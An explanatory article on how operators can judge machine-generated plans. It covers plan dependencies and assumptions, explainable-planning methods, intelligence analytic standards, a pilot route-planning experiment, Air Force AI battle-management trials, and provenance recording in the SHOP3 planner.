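# What operators need to know about a machine-generated plan: sensitivity to change, reliance on single agents and underlying assumptions

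## What is a machine-generated plan, and what does its operator need to ask of it?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions before anyone carries them out. It produces a plan, which is an ordered set of actions, usually assigned to agents, that leads from a given starting situation to a goal. The agents may be people, vehicles, robots or other programs. The planner is the software that produces the plan, and the operator is the person who approves the plan, supervises its execution or can stop it. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) lists energy grids, warehouses, air traffic control, search and rescue, and healthcare among the fields that now use planners.

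An operator usually receives a machine-generated plan as a list of steps. The list shows what should happen and in which order, but not which facts the steps depend on, where those facts came from, or how much can change before the goal becomes unreachable.

### How a planner builds a plan

A planner works from a domain model, which describes the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before an agent can perform it, and effects, which the action makes true or false. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with the Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it drives, or it may topple over. "Move" therefore has three preconditions: the robot is at the first location, its arm is tucked, and it is crouching. Its effects are that the robot is at the second location and no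 longer at the first. "Tuck" has no preconditions, and it both tucks the arm and lowers the body. At the start, the robot and a block are at location 1 and the robot's hand is empty. The goal is to have the block at location 2. The planner returns four actions: pick up the block, tuck, move, and put down the block.

In the notation of Chakraborti and colleagues, a planning problem is a model M = ⟨D, I, G⟩. The domain D = ⟨F, A⟩ consists of F, the facts that can be true or false, and A, the actions. I is the set of facts true at the start, and G is the set that must be true at the end. Every action a has a cost, a set pre(a) of preconditions, a set eff⁺(a) of facts it adds, and a set eff⁻(a) of facts it deletes. An agent can perform action a only in a state that contains all of pre(a). A sequence of actions solves the problem if performing them in order from I leads to a state that contains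 G, and the optimal plan is the solution with the lowest total cost.

The planner checks its plans only against M. If I contains a fact that is false in the world, the planner can still return a plan that passes every check but fails when someone carries it out.

Preconditions and effects connect the steps of a plan. "Tuck" is in the Fetch's plan because it supplies two preconditions of "move", while the starting situation supplies the third, the robot's location. Planning researchers call each connection a causal link. The links are obvious in a plan of four steps, but in longer plans they can span hours. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) describes a plan for an electricity network in which the planner reverses the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. The step looks pointless at that hour, but it lets the network meet the evening peak without overheating,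 and by evening the load would be too high to change the configuration.

Some planners start from tasks instead of goals. The domain model of a hierarchical task network (HTN) planner contains methods as well as actions, and each method describes a way to break one task into smaller ones. For the task "send an image of the objective", a method might call for travelling to a viewpoint, taking the image and transmitting it, and another method might split the travelling into legs. The planner picks a method that applies, splits the task, and does the same with each subtask until only actions that an agent can perform directly remain. If the subtasks conflict, the planner backtracks and tries another method. *Provenance-Based Assessment of Plans in Context* (Friedman, Goldman and colleagues, 2020) uses an HTN planner called SHOP3, which generates actions in the order in which agents will execute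 them.

### What the operator decides

Before execution, the operator can approve the plan, reject it or ask for a revision, which can take several rounds. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) describes revision as a negotiation. The user adds a constraint, such as ruling out a certain action, and the planner solves the constrained problem. The user then compares the new plan with the old one and decides whether to continue. The user may also finish convinced that their own plan is better than anything the planner can produce.

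During execution the operator monitors progress and can let the plan run, stop it, or call for a new plan from the current situation. Fox and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle on an inspection tour. At time 215 on the plan's clock, while observing one inspection point, the vehicle detected that two waypoints further along the route had no connection between them, although the model listed one. No step had failed yet, and the step that needed the connection was not due until time 401. The monitoring software kept a list of the fixed facts that the plan's actions required. The missing connection was on that list, so the software triggered replanning. Fox and colleagues note that people more often discover a plan's failure too late to replan efficiently.

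Approving a plan is harder than monitoring it in one respect. A monitoring operator can judge whether an observed deviation matters, but an operator approving the plan has to consider deviations that have not happened, and the list of steps doesn't show which ones to consider.

### Two vehicles and one image

Friedman and colleagues at the research company SIFT demonstrate their method on a small plan to transmit a high-resolution image of a target called objective1. The plan uses two agents, an aerial vehicle called flier1 and a ground rover called rover0. In the simplified version described here, which leaves out some of the original's beliefs and steps, each vehicle travels to its position, takes an image and sends it. One image is enough to achieve the goal. The flier relies on an elevation map and the rover on a terrain map. Both also rely on the same belief, V, that the objective is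 visible from a certain waypoint.

If the rover in this plan gets stuck, the flier can still deliver the image, and an error in the terrain map does not harm the flight. But if V is false, neither vehicle will get its picture, even if both travel exactly as planned. The operator cannot see this from the order of the steps or their assignment to vehicles.

Friedman and colleagues name five things that human operators must understand about a machine-generated plan. One is its sensitivity to changes in the world. In this example, operators need to know that the goal can still be achieved if the terrain map is lost, but not if V is lost. Another is the plan's reliance on individual actors. When both vehicles are available, neither is indispensable. If the flier is grounded for repairs, the goal depends on the rover alone, even though the rover's own steps have not changed.

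Operators must also understand how diverse the plan's information sources are. The number of sources is a poor guide to this, because two maps offer little protection if both routes need the same third piece of information. *Provenance-Based Interpretation of Multi-Agent Information Analysis* (Friedman, Rye and colleagues, 2020), a companion paper on intelligence work, illustrates this with a fictional exercise. Three lines of evidence place a cargo ship in the United States: its transponder signal, a shipping news report and a Twitter post. Without the transponder data, two lines remain, but both depend on the same kind of software operation, which picks out names in text. If that operation also can't be trusted, the conclusion has no support left.

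A plan also depends on core assumptions, which are claims accepted as true without anyone having established them. In an example from Friedman and colleagues, using a rover's GPS sensor to measure the rover's position assumes that the sensor is on the rover. Every belief and step that uses the position also depends on that assumption. V may be an assumption too, or it may be a well-founded belief derived from survey data, and the operator's next move depends on which it is.

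Finally, operators need to know how risky the plan is. Friedman and colleagues assess risk by the reliability of what goes into the plan, so a doubtful map makes the steps that use it doubtful too. In everyday use, risk also includes how bad a failure would be. Losing a rover would be worse than missing a photograph, but a confidence score for the goal doesn't measure how bad either would be.

The five overlap. For example, a vehicle's breakdown is also a change in the world, and an unfounded assumption is also a source of risk. They are better read as ways of asking what must be true for the plan to work than as separate measurements.

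### Where the five needs come from

Part of the list's ancestry lies in explainable planning, the research field concerned with making automated plans understandable to people. Fox and colleagues set out six questions that users put to a planner, and much later work starts from them:

1. *Why did you do that?* The user may not see which later action this one supports. If the plan is short, the user more probably has an alternative in mind and has not said so.
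2. *Why didn't you do something else?* Now the user names the alternative. The answer should point to a flaw in a plan that includes it, or show that the planner's own plan is no worse.
3. *Why is your proposal more efficient, safer or cheaper than what I would have done?* The user names a yardstick too, which may differ from the one the planner used.
4. *Why can't you do that?* This comes up when the planner finds no plan at all. Proving that none exists can take an exhaustive search, and condensing such a search into an argument a person can follow is extremely hard.
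5. *Why do I need to replan at this point?* The user wants to know which fact the plan was depending on that has turned out to be false, or why the change matters.
6. *Why do I not need to replan at this point?* The user has seen something surprising. The answer has to show that the plan can absorb it, or that the planner expected it all along.

Most of these questions are about the planner's choice of actions. The two about replanning are about what the plan depends on, but a user has no reason to ask them until something unexpected happens. Friedman and colleagues raise such questions when the plan is being approved, asking, for example, what will happen if a particular rover breaks down.

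They also check their own method against the six questions. The method can explain why an action is in the plan. It partly answers the questions about comparative merit and replanning, but it cannot explain why the planner left an action out or could not use it. These limits arise because the method works from a provenance record, which shows the sources, activities and agents from which each belief or step derives. That record covers only the plan the planner returned, not the options it passed over.

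The rest of the ancestry lies in intelligence analysis, where people also have to decide how far to rely on a finished product they did not see being made. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets rules for such products across the country's intelligence agencies, including Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015), which contains nine standards of analytic tradecraft. The standards date from 2007, and the intelligence community's page *IC Analytic Standards* records revisions in 2015 and June 2023.

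ICD 203 is most useful on assumptions, which it defines as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument". Analysts should distinguish these from the underlying information. When an assumption is the linchpin of an argument or bridges an important gap in the information, they should state it explicitly and explain what happens to the judgement if it is wrong. Where appropriate, they should also name indicators, which are observations that would change the judgement. Applied to the flier and the rover, the standard would require a note with the plan that identifies V as an assumption, states that both routes fail without it, and describes what sighting on the way would show V to be false.

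The same directive separates the likelihood of an event from confidence in the basis for the judgement, which includes the quantity and quality of the sources. It defines the terms for likelihood, so that "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The distinction is useful to an operator thinking about risk, because "the rover will probably get through" doesn't show whether the estimate is based on a fresh survey or on a map ten years out of date.

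ICD 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, sets the rules on sources. Its 2015 text replaced the 2007 version that Friedman and colleagues cite. Analysts must add a citation wherever a specific part of the analysis depends on a source, and describe what affects that source's quality, such as its age, its possible bias or the chance of deliberate deception. ODNI also strongly encourages a summary of the whole source base, covering which sources matter most to the key judgements and which ones corroborate or contradict each other. Operators need closely related information about a machine-generated plan, namely how diverse its sources are.

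The third influence from intelligence work is an empirical study. In *When Is Analysis Sufficient?*, Zelik, Patterson and Woods (2007) asked nine professional intelligence analysts to play the supervisor of two junior colleagues who had each written a briefing on the safety of liquefied natural gas. The participants had to decide whether each analysis was rigorous enough to send to a decision maker, first from the briefing alone and then with documents showing how the junior analyst had worked. Seeing the process influenced their judgements of rigour. An operator who has to approve a plan is in a similar position.

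From these sessions, together with earlier research and feedback from other analysts, Zelik and colleagues derived eight attributes of rigorous analysis:

- how many hypotheses the analyst explored
- how widely the analyst searched for information
- how well the analyst cross-checked it
- how closely the analyst examined the stance of each source
- how sensitive the conclusions are to the loss of support
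- how far the analyst drew on specialists
- how thoroughly the analyst integrated the material
- how far other people criticised the reasoning

High rigour in sensitivity means having a strategy for considering how strong an explanation would remain if individual supporting sources proved invalid. Friedman and colleagues, who cite a 2010 chapter by the same three researchers, apply this idea to plans by removing a source or an agent and checking which goals can still be reached.

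The study had only nine participants, and its materials were smaller than real intelligence products. Two of the nine were supervisors in their daily work, and at first they tended to prefer the briefing that the researchers had designed to reflect the weaker process. Participants generally found that briefing better presented. Two people are too few to support conclusions about supervisors in general, but their preference illustrates a risk that operators also face, which is that a well-presented product can come from a weak process. The two analyses also differed less in overall rigour than the researchers had intended. Each was stronger on some attributes and weaker on others, which may explain why the participants disagreed.

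Zelik and colleagues also quote an objection from Betts, who argued in 1978 that people at the top of the intelligence chain have no time to scrutinise methods, and that remedies demanding more of their attention are "conceptually valid but operationally weak". The same objection applies to an operator with several vehicles to watch, who may have no more time than they do. Zelik and colleagues answer that the idea of rigour helps only if it makes an analysis easier to judge. A display of a plan's dependencies likewise helps only if it makes the plan easier to judge.

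None of the five needs comes from a study of people supervising automated plans. The six questions came from planning researchers thinking about what users ask, the directives regulate written intelligence, and the participants in the rigour study judged briefings. In their companion paper, Friedman and colleagues gave nearly the same list of needs for intelligence analysts (confidence, risk, sensitivity, pertinence and diversity) and named a user study as an important next step. The five needs therefore rest on reasoning from one kind of oversight to another. That reasoning is plausible because a plan, like a briefing, depends on information that somebody collected, but it is incomplete because a plan also has to be carried out, by vehicles that can run out of battery. ICD 203 and ICD 206 contain no equivalent to asking which vehicle the plan cannot reach its goal without.

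### Why this plan, whose model, and what it rests on

An explanation of a plan can show why the planner chose it, how the planner's model of the world differs from the user's, or what the plan depends on. An operator who receives a good explanation of one kind may mistake it for another. The five needs all concern what the plan depends on.

Explaining a choice usually means comparing it with an alternative. A contrastive explanation answers "why A rather than B?" by constructing a plan that contains B and comparing the two plans. Fox and colleagues give the example of two rovers that must send back rock data, soil data and an image. The planner's original plan takes 53 time units. To explain why Rover0 collects the rock sample, they remove that action and run the planner again. In the new plan, Rover1 does all the work and the mission takes 63 units, so using Rover0 saves 10 units. Rover1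 does everything in the new plan because Rover0 cannot reach the soil site and only Rover1 carries a camera suited to the image.

The last discovery matters most to the person approving the plan. Losing Rover0 before the start would add ten time units to the plan, whereas losing Rover1 would make two of the three goals unachievable. This information was in the problem description from the beginning, but it came up incidentally, in a conversation about which rover should pick up a rock.

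People readily ask contrastive questions. Krarup and colleagues showed 15 participants plans in three scenarios and collected 168 questions, of which 157 began with "why". About 90 per cent were contrastive and concerned a specific decision in the plan. The most common type, with 75 instances, was why the plan contained a certain action. The study is good evidence of what comes to mind when people look at a plan whose model they know well, but weak evidence that they need nothing else, because people seldom ask about a dependency they have no reason to suspect. Krarup and colleagues recognise a class of "global" explanations, which includes those about the assumptions on which a plan rests, but set it aside to concentrate on specific decisions.

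Model reconciliation, which Chakraborti and colleagues introduced in 2017, addresses cases where a user judges a plan by a different model from the planner's. Someone who does not know that the Fetch robot must tuck its arm before driving, for example, will see an unnecessary step in its plan. Explaining the planner's whole domain model would give the user too much detail, so the software searches for the smallest change to the user's model that makes the plan optimal in that model. For the Fetch, the only correction needed is that moving requires a tucked arm.

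Suppose an operator asks why the plan sends the flier before the rover. The planner constructs the alternative, with the rover first, and it takes longer. The operator also believed that the flier could not transmit images by itself, and correcting the operator's model resolves this. The operator now agrees with every action in the plan and has good reason to think that no better plan exists. However, neither explanation has mentioned V. The first compares two plans and the second compares two models, and such comparisons reveal only differences. Because both plans use V and both models assume it, neither method can reveal that the image will never arrive if V is false.

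An operator who doubts V fares only a little better. In the framework of Krarup and colleagues, users question a plan by adding constraints to it, but they start from essentially the same initial situation as the planner, so the framework doesn't let them dispute V. Model reconciliation covers differences about the starting situation, but its corrections, by definition, always move the user's model towards the planner's. An operator who doubts that the objective is visible may learn that the planner's model includes this assumption, which is no evidence that the assumption is true. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for further dialogue in which the human corrects the robot's model instead, though their method does not supply the grounds for such a correction. To judge V, the operator needs to know where it came from and what would fail without it.

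An operator deciding whether to trust a plan needs to know what it depends on, which a comparison with alternatives doesn't show. Even a complete account of those dependencies leaves open whether a cheaper or faster plan exists, so an operator deciding whether to revise the plan needs the comparison.

Researchers have given these aims unequal attention. In *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020) sorted the field's work into explanations of the planning algorithm, the model and the plan, and found a burst of papers on model reconciliation. Friedman and colleagues contrasted their own work with the research in that survey, arguing that most earlier work took the background knowledge in the planner's model as fixed, whereas they wanted to trace it to its sources. Contrastive explanation and model reconciliation,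 the two leading approaches, have remained prominent. Sarwar's 2025 thesis, on systems that mix discrete steps with continuous change, covers both in its explanatory chapters, along with the reasons why some problems have no solution.

The most recent overview, *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026), is broader. It lists three things that may need explaining: the sequence of decisions and what influenced it, the algorithm, and the environment, including any discrepancy between the system's model and reality. It reports that causal links, which connect steps to one another and to the starting situation, are widely used to justify single actions. An operator cannot learn from these links what the planner's starting facts were based on. The overview also finds that the field still lacks a unified taxonomy of explanations, and its open questions include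 how to account for events that the system's model did not capture. An example would be two vehicles arriving at the right waypoint and finding the objective hidden from view.

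## What goes wrong when operators see only the steps?

When a storm moves across an airliner's route, the crew may need to judge a new route that software, not the crew, has worked out. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested how pilots respond when the software proposes a bad route. Some experienced pilots accepted it, although they had the weather data on their screens and most of them had worked out an alternative.

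### Thirty pilots, three versions of a planner

The experiment used a program with two screens. One showed a map with the aircraft, the possible routes and the weather, either current or as forecast for an hour ahead. The other listed the legs of a route with the turbulence on each, and compared up to four routes by arrival time, fuel and distance. Thirty airline pilots took part, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions:

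- *Sketching only.* The pilot built a route by clicking on navigational fixes, the named points that airways connect. The computer filled in altitudes, fuel and arrival time.
- *Suggestions on request.* The pilot could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- *Automatic suggestion.* The computer also proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem, with the limits set to no turbulence and no precipitation.

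All the pilots had access to the same weather data. They worked through the same four cases in the same order and said aloud what they were thinking.

Case 3 was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio through scattered thunderstorms, some of them too tall to fly over. The computer automatically suggested an eastern route between two severe storm cells. This route avoided bad weather only if the forecast was right. Summer thunderstorms in Texas are volatile, and the two cells could have grown together. If a pilot allowed light turbulence and light precipitation, the computer instead proposed a western route, which Layton and colleagues considered more reasonable.

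The eastern route was poor because the computer's search did not account for how wrong the forecast might be, so it counted a narrow gap between two storms as clear air. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer version of the study by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, sets out what a description of the situation should contain for this task, including measures of uncertainty about the forecasts.

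| Number of pilots (out of 10) who chose | Sketching only | Suggestions on request | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: the computer's route, close to the storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 2: a slower southern route | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Case 3: the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 4: the slightly faster northern route | 5 | 5 | 7 |

Layton and colleagues use "brittleness" for this kind of failure, in which software works well in the situations its designers anticipated but breaks down in others. Smith and colleagues later traced it to four causes in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (1997). Designers cannot foresee every scenario, sometimes deliberately simplify the task to save time or money, misjudge how their system will behave, and make mistakes in building it. An operator who sees only a list of steps cannot detect any of these problems, or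 tell whether a route passes through open sky or through a gap that may close.

### Why pilots accepted the poor route

Nine of the ten pilots who received the automatic suggestion in Case 3 worked out routes on both sides of the weather, compared with five of the sketchers and three of those who could request suggestions. At least three of the four who accepted the poor route had therefore looked at an alternative in detail, so they did not simply trust the computer without checking.

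In the think-aloud records, several pilots noted the computer's eastern route and then produced the western route for comparison. They rejected the western route only because the turbulence display showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes in its last third. With no other candidate in mind, they went back to the eastern route. They had judged the western route strictly, but showed no sign of asking what would happen on the eastern route if the storms moved.

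The pilots knew enough to ask about the route. *Enroute Flight Planning* (Smith and McCoy, 1991), a progress report written before the experiment was finished, records that all four judged it a very poor choice when the researchers went through the options with them afterwards.

In Case 1, all 30 pilots chose to pass north of a storm. The ten who sketched their route had to build it one leg at a time, and at one fix they had to decide whether to turn towards the destination or stay north a little longer. They zoomed in to choose and saw that the shorter leg passed close to the forecast storm. That led them to consider that the storm might not follow the forecast, and six of them took a wider route. Most pilots with the other two versions looked at the computer's finished route on the national map, where it seemed fine, and accepted it. At that scale, it was hard to see how much the route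 depended on the forecast being right. Every route chosen was reasonable, so nobody came to harm in the simulation.

The researchers had missed it too. They had predicted in general terms that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertainty, but did not realise this applied to Case 1 until they saw the results.

For these reasons, Layton and colleagues thought "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. The word suggests that pilots should trust the computer less or check its work more, but the pilots in Case 3 did check. A designer needs to know which display the pilots were looking at, what they were deciding, and which questions that decision did or did not prompt them to ask.

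Having people do the planning themselves is not enough to solve the problem, because they make mistakes too. One sketcher reached the poor eastern route without any help, choosing each fix on local grounds and never comparing east with west as a whole. Another flew all the way round the eastern side of the storms, using 24 per cent more fuel than the western route needed. Some pilots planned the first minutes of the flight from the forecast map when they should have used the current one, apparently without realising which they were looking at.

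In Case 2, on a flight from Oakland to Joliet, the computer's suggestions clearly helped. The storm looked smaller to the south, but that side had headwinds and the north had tailwinds. Four of the ten sketchers went south, which used about 3 per cent more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three of the sketchers had never opened the wind display. The computer's search included the winds, and 19 of the 20 pilots who could use it went north. The software handled what its model contained better than the pilots did, but it could not warn them about what the model left out.

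### What ten pilots per group can show

The difference in Case 2 was statistically significant (p = 0.044), as was the difference between the routes in Case 1. Layton and colleagues report no such test for the choices in Case 3. The chi-square test they used for Case 2 gives a p-value of about 0.30 on the Case 3 counts. If the version of the software made no difference, chance would still produce a spread at least that uneven about three times in ten. The longer version of the study states that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment", which is strong wording for a difference between four pilots and one.

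The middle group's result is especially uncertain. Smith and McCoy's progress report gives interim figures of four out of ten for automatic suggestions, one out of seven for sketching and none out of nine for suggestions on request. The published figure for suggestions on request is three out of ten. One additional pilot cannot explain that change, so the researchers must have reclassified some routes or changed the sample.

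The experiment also contained only one case with a poor suggestion, which the researchers had picked for that purpose, so the figure of 40 per cent does not measure how often pilots accept bad routes in service. The think-aloud records are better evidence. They show pilots neglecting uncertainty, a problem that does not depend on the exact count, and the same neglect appears in Case 1, where the numbers are much clearer.

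The team then repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, the ground staff who plan and follow flights, and described it in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*. The 1997 analysis pooled the dispatchers with the original 30 pilots. It concluded that a suggestion shown while a person is still working out the problem affects both how they assess the situation and how they evaluate the alternatives. A poor suggestion can strongly influence them towards a poor decision. Including a second profession makes the finding more credible, but the pooled analysis is not independent confirmation because more than half of its participants were the original pilots. Dispatchers still plan routes, and Kwon reports in *Aerospace America* that some now do so with AI software that searches weather and congestion data.

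### Plans in seconds: the Air Force experiments

The flight planner offered pilots one route at a time, but current military software can produce options faster than anyone can read them. In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In these experiments, company and military programmers built planning tools for battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation.

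DASH-2, in July 2025, was about matching weapons and aircraft to targets. Staff using traditional methods produced three courses of action, or candidate plans, in about 16 minutes, while software produced ten in roughly eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Major General Robert Claude told reporters that not all of the software's plans were viable. The errors were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right kind of sensor in particular weather. An operator who sees only the steps could miss such an error, because the steps can include a camera but leave out its need for a clear sky.

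The official account, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), reports that the software was about as accurate as people. This is compatible with Claude's remarks, since people also make mistakes. The account also reports that changing a single algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from one tool from 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent, so one flaw caused at least two-thirds of that tool's invalid recommendations.

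Having many options helps less when they all share a flaw. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) reports that the tools ranked their options and often gave reasons for the ranking. Operators therefore didn't have to read every option. But if all 300 options for a problem rest on the same wrong assumption about the weather, as the routes of both the flier and the rover rested on one assumption about visibility, the top-ranked option is no safer than the rest.

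DASH-3, in the autumn of 2025, compared tools with people on broader tasks, including protecting a disabled ship and moving aircraft away from a damaged base. Henley reports for the Air Force in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 per cent of the best tool's courses of action were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options met the same standard.

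The conditions favoured the software in several ways. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* that the problems were deliberately outside the participants' normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone worked with unclassified stand-ins for the real data and had to absorb about 20 pages of briefing documents under time pressure. The company behind the best tool had cleaned and reformatted all of that material beforehand. The 97 per cent was also the best result among seven teams, and Henley gives no figure for the other six. Ohlund said none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use.

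The result still matters, because real operations also put people under pressure with unfamiliar information, and software that retains every page of a briefing has an advantage there. The treatment of weather matters more for deciding how far to rely on a plan. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosted the experiment, said in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that weather was a key focus for the crew to work through and was perhaps difficult to code for. Ohlund said that it was not a primary focus. Either way, the planner learns of a closed airfield only once the closure is certain. The 97 per cent is therefore little evidence of how the software would handle a forecast that might be wrong, which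 was the 1994 planner's weakness.

The 2026 experiments have not produced a newer comparison of accuracy. In May the Air Force linked three kinds of tool. The first recommended what could be done about a target, the second ranked the weapons or other capabilities for doing it, and the third added the supporting aircraft and equipment. One officer said a team could now complete five or six taskings in the time one had taken. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes Ohlund as saying data analysis was still under way, and gives no viability rate. Linking the tools also makes the finished plan harder to judge, because each tool takes the previous one's output as given. An operator who sees only the final course of action cannot tell where an error arose.

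*DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley's account of a later DASH, contains no accuracy figures either. In it, Ohlund says that the experiments are moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. A viability score will be harder to define for such problems.

### If the planner is better than the operator

These results strengthen the objection that if software plans better than people, people have no reason to examine its plans. Stassis (2026), in *‘Let the AI do it’*, reports that Frank Kendall, a former secretary of the Air Force, told a roundtable in July that machines can outperform human operators in some instances. Smith and McCoy conceded in 1991 that it would be silly to insist on keeping a person involved if a computer were a perfect problem-solver, always available and always on time.

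The objection holds even if the planner is imperfect. Suppose that 97 per cent of its plans are good, and that staff replace any plan the operator rejects with their own, which is good 48 per cent of the time. Rejecting a bad plan then gives a 48 per cent chance of getting a good one instead, while rejecting a good plan gives a 52 per cent chance of getting a bad one. Because good plans are so much more common, the review does more harm than good unless the operator is about 35 times as likely to reject a bad plan as a good one. An operator who rejected half of the bad plans could reject little more than 1 per cent of the good ones before the review did net harm. Few people could tell good plans from bad that reliably by reading a list of steps.

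Now suppose the operator sends a rejected plan back to the planner, and the replacement is also viable 97 per cent of the time. Review then increases the number of viable plans whenever the operator is even slightly more likely to reject a bad plan than a good one. The operator's options after a rejection matter as much as the planner's accuracy.

That second calculation assumes that whatever was wrong with the old plan doesn't affect the new plan's chances. The DASH-2 tool with a single dominant flaw shows why this may be false. A planner that starts again from the same mistaken assumption is likely to repeat the error. To get a better plan, the operator has to know what the rejected plan relied on and tell the planner what to stop relying on.

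An operator also cannot tell from an average whether the plan on the screen is one of the 97 or one of the three. Failures are concentrated in situations where the planner's model differs from the world, as it did when the flight planner was given a doubtful forecast. In Cases 1, 2 and 4, every route the pilots chose was acceptable, including those the computer had suggested, so a pilot would have had good reason to trust its suggestion in Case 3, which was wrong. A success rate is useful for a particular plan only if the present situation resembles those in which it was measured, and the operator cannot judge the resemblance without knowing which conditions the plan needs. Like a confidence score, a success rate also doesn't show how bad a failure would be.

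The operator may also have information that the planner lacks. The pilots in Case 3 knew how quickly Texas storms can grow, which the planner could not represent. In Case 4, on a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans, the northern route round a storm was three minutes faster, but the storm was moving towards it. Ten of the 30 pilots chose to go south, which used about 2 per cent more fuel but left a wider margin. Layton and colleagues saw no objective way to say who was right, since pilots weigh fuel against risk differently, but a planner that minimises fuel fixes that weighting before the operator sees the route.

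The objection is strongest for routine tasks where conditions match those of the tests, failures have minor consequences and there is no time to deliberate. Reading each plan may then waste effort, and people do better to examine the planner itself. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley) describes how the Air Force did some of this in May 2026, when it asked operators to stress-test the tools' decision logic and identify its limits. After such testing, someone still has to notice when conditions have moved outside those limits.

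Operators who know more than the computer can't use that knowledge if they don't see where it applies. The pilots in Case 3 could call up the forecast, the current radar and the route, but nothing on their screens showed that the route was safe only if the two storm cells stayed where the forecast put them. Layton and colleagues suggested having the computer show the best route on each side of a storm, or warn when a route passed too close to developing weather. They cautioned that people might then fixate on the options shown and miss a better one. Their experiment tested neither remedy, so it does not show whether such displays improve decisions. To give this kind of warning, the software must record what each part of the route depends on.

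## How can a plan show what each step depends on?

Before a planner adds a step to a plan, it checks the step's preconditions. It then has much of the information an operator would want about the step's dependencies, but planners normally discard this and return only the steps. Researchers have tried to keep this information since the early days of the field, and Polyak and Tate's *Rationale in Planning* reviews their attempts. Tate's planner Nonlin, for example, kept a table of conditions. An entry might show that scaffolding had to be up by a certain step, and which earlier step put it up.

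Hayes, another early researcher, wrote a planner for a robot that pushes boxes between rooms. The planner linked every step to the decision that introduced it. If the robot found a door locked on its way to a box, the planner could trace the failed step to the decision to use that door. It threw out that decision and whatever followed from it, but kept the steps for pushing the box once the robot got there. Work like this inspired truth-maintenance systems, which record why a reasoning program holds each of its beliefs. Friedman and colleagues adapted an algorithm from those systems to show operators what a plan depends on.

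### Proving that a step has a purpose

*Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users* (Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues, 2012) uses causal links to explain individual steps. In its example, a plan for emailing a picture from a smartphone begins with opening the photo album, and the user asks why. The software answers with a chain of reasons. Opening the album puts the phone in album mode, which the user needs in order to select a picture. The user must select a picture before pressing "send by email", and pressing that button is part of sending the picture, the task the user set.

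The software constructs each chain as a formal proof. It can prove that a step s has a reason, written Nec(s), in four ways:

- s achieves one of the goals.
- s supplies a precondition of another step that has a reason.
- The original problem already contained s as a task.
- The planner introduced s while splitting up a task that has a reason.

The prototype found such proofs within a few seconds. A chain through a large plan may have dozens of links, so the software can also show how whole tasks relate to each other. The user then learns that displaying a picture prepares for sending it, without reading about each button.

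"Nec" is short for "necessary", but a proof shows only that the step serves a purpose in this plan. If the flier and the rover both send an image, the rules give a reason for each vehicle's steps, even though the goal could still be met if either vehicle were lost. Seegebarth and colleagues also treat the problem description, including the starting facts, as "unquestionable", so the proofs stop there. An operator who asked about V, the belief that the objective is visible from a certain waypoint, could find out which steps use it but not where it came from.

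### What SHOP3 records

Friedman and colleagues extended the planner SHOP3 to trace a plan back beyond its starting facts. *Hierarchical Task Network Planning in Common Lisp* (Goldman and Kuter, 2019) describes how SHOP3 checks preconditions. The planner keeps its own description of the state of the world and updates it with the effects of each action it adds to the plan. It tries the methods for a task in the order the domain's author listed them, and tests their preconditions against that description.

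As it plans, the extended version stores a causal link for each precondition that an earlier action made true. In the example, the rover drives from waypoint 0 to waypoint 3 and then to waypoint 1, so a link connects the second leg to the first, which brings the rover to waypoint 3. Goldman, Kuter and Freedman (2020) had already added these links to SHOP3 so that it could repair broken plans, in work for a workshop at the planning conference ICAPS.

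SHOP3 also records which part of the domain model justified each choice, either the method that split a task or the definition of an action. Friedman and colleagues do not record where those definitions came from, but they point out that developers usually keep domain models in version-control software, so extending the trace to the person who wrote a definition would be fairly simple.

The sources of the starting facts are harder to record, because SHOP3 doesn't receive them. Goldman and Kuter write that the planner assumes it has all the information it needs. In their delivery example, that includes every distance between locations. In a working robot system, another program usually assembles the starting situation from the user's requests, a map database and signals from the vehicles. That program has to label each fact with its source, and SHOP3 then carries the labels along the causal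 links. Without this labelling, operators can trace a step back only to the starting situation, as in the work of Seegebarth and colleagues.

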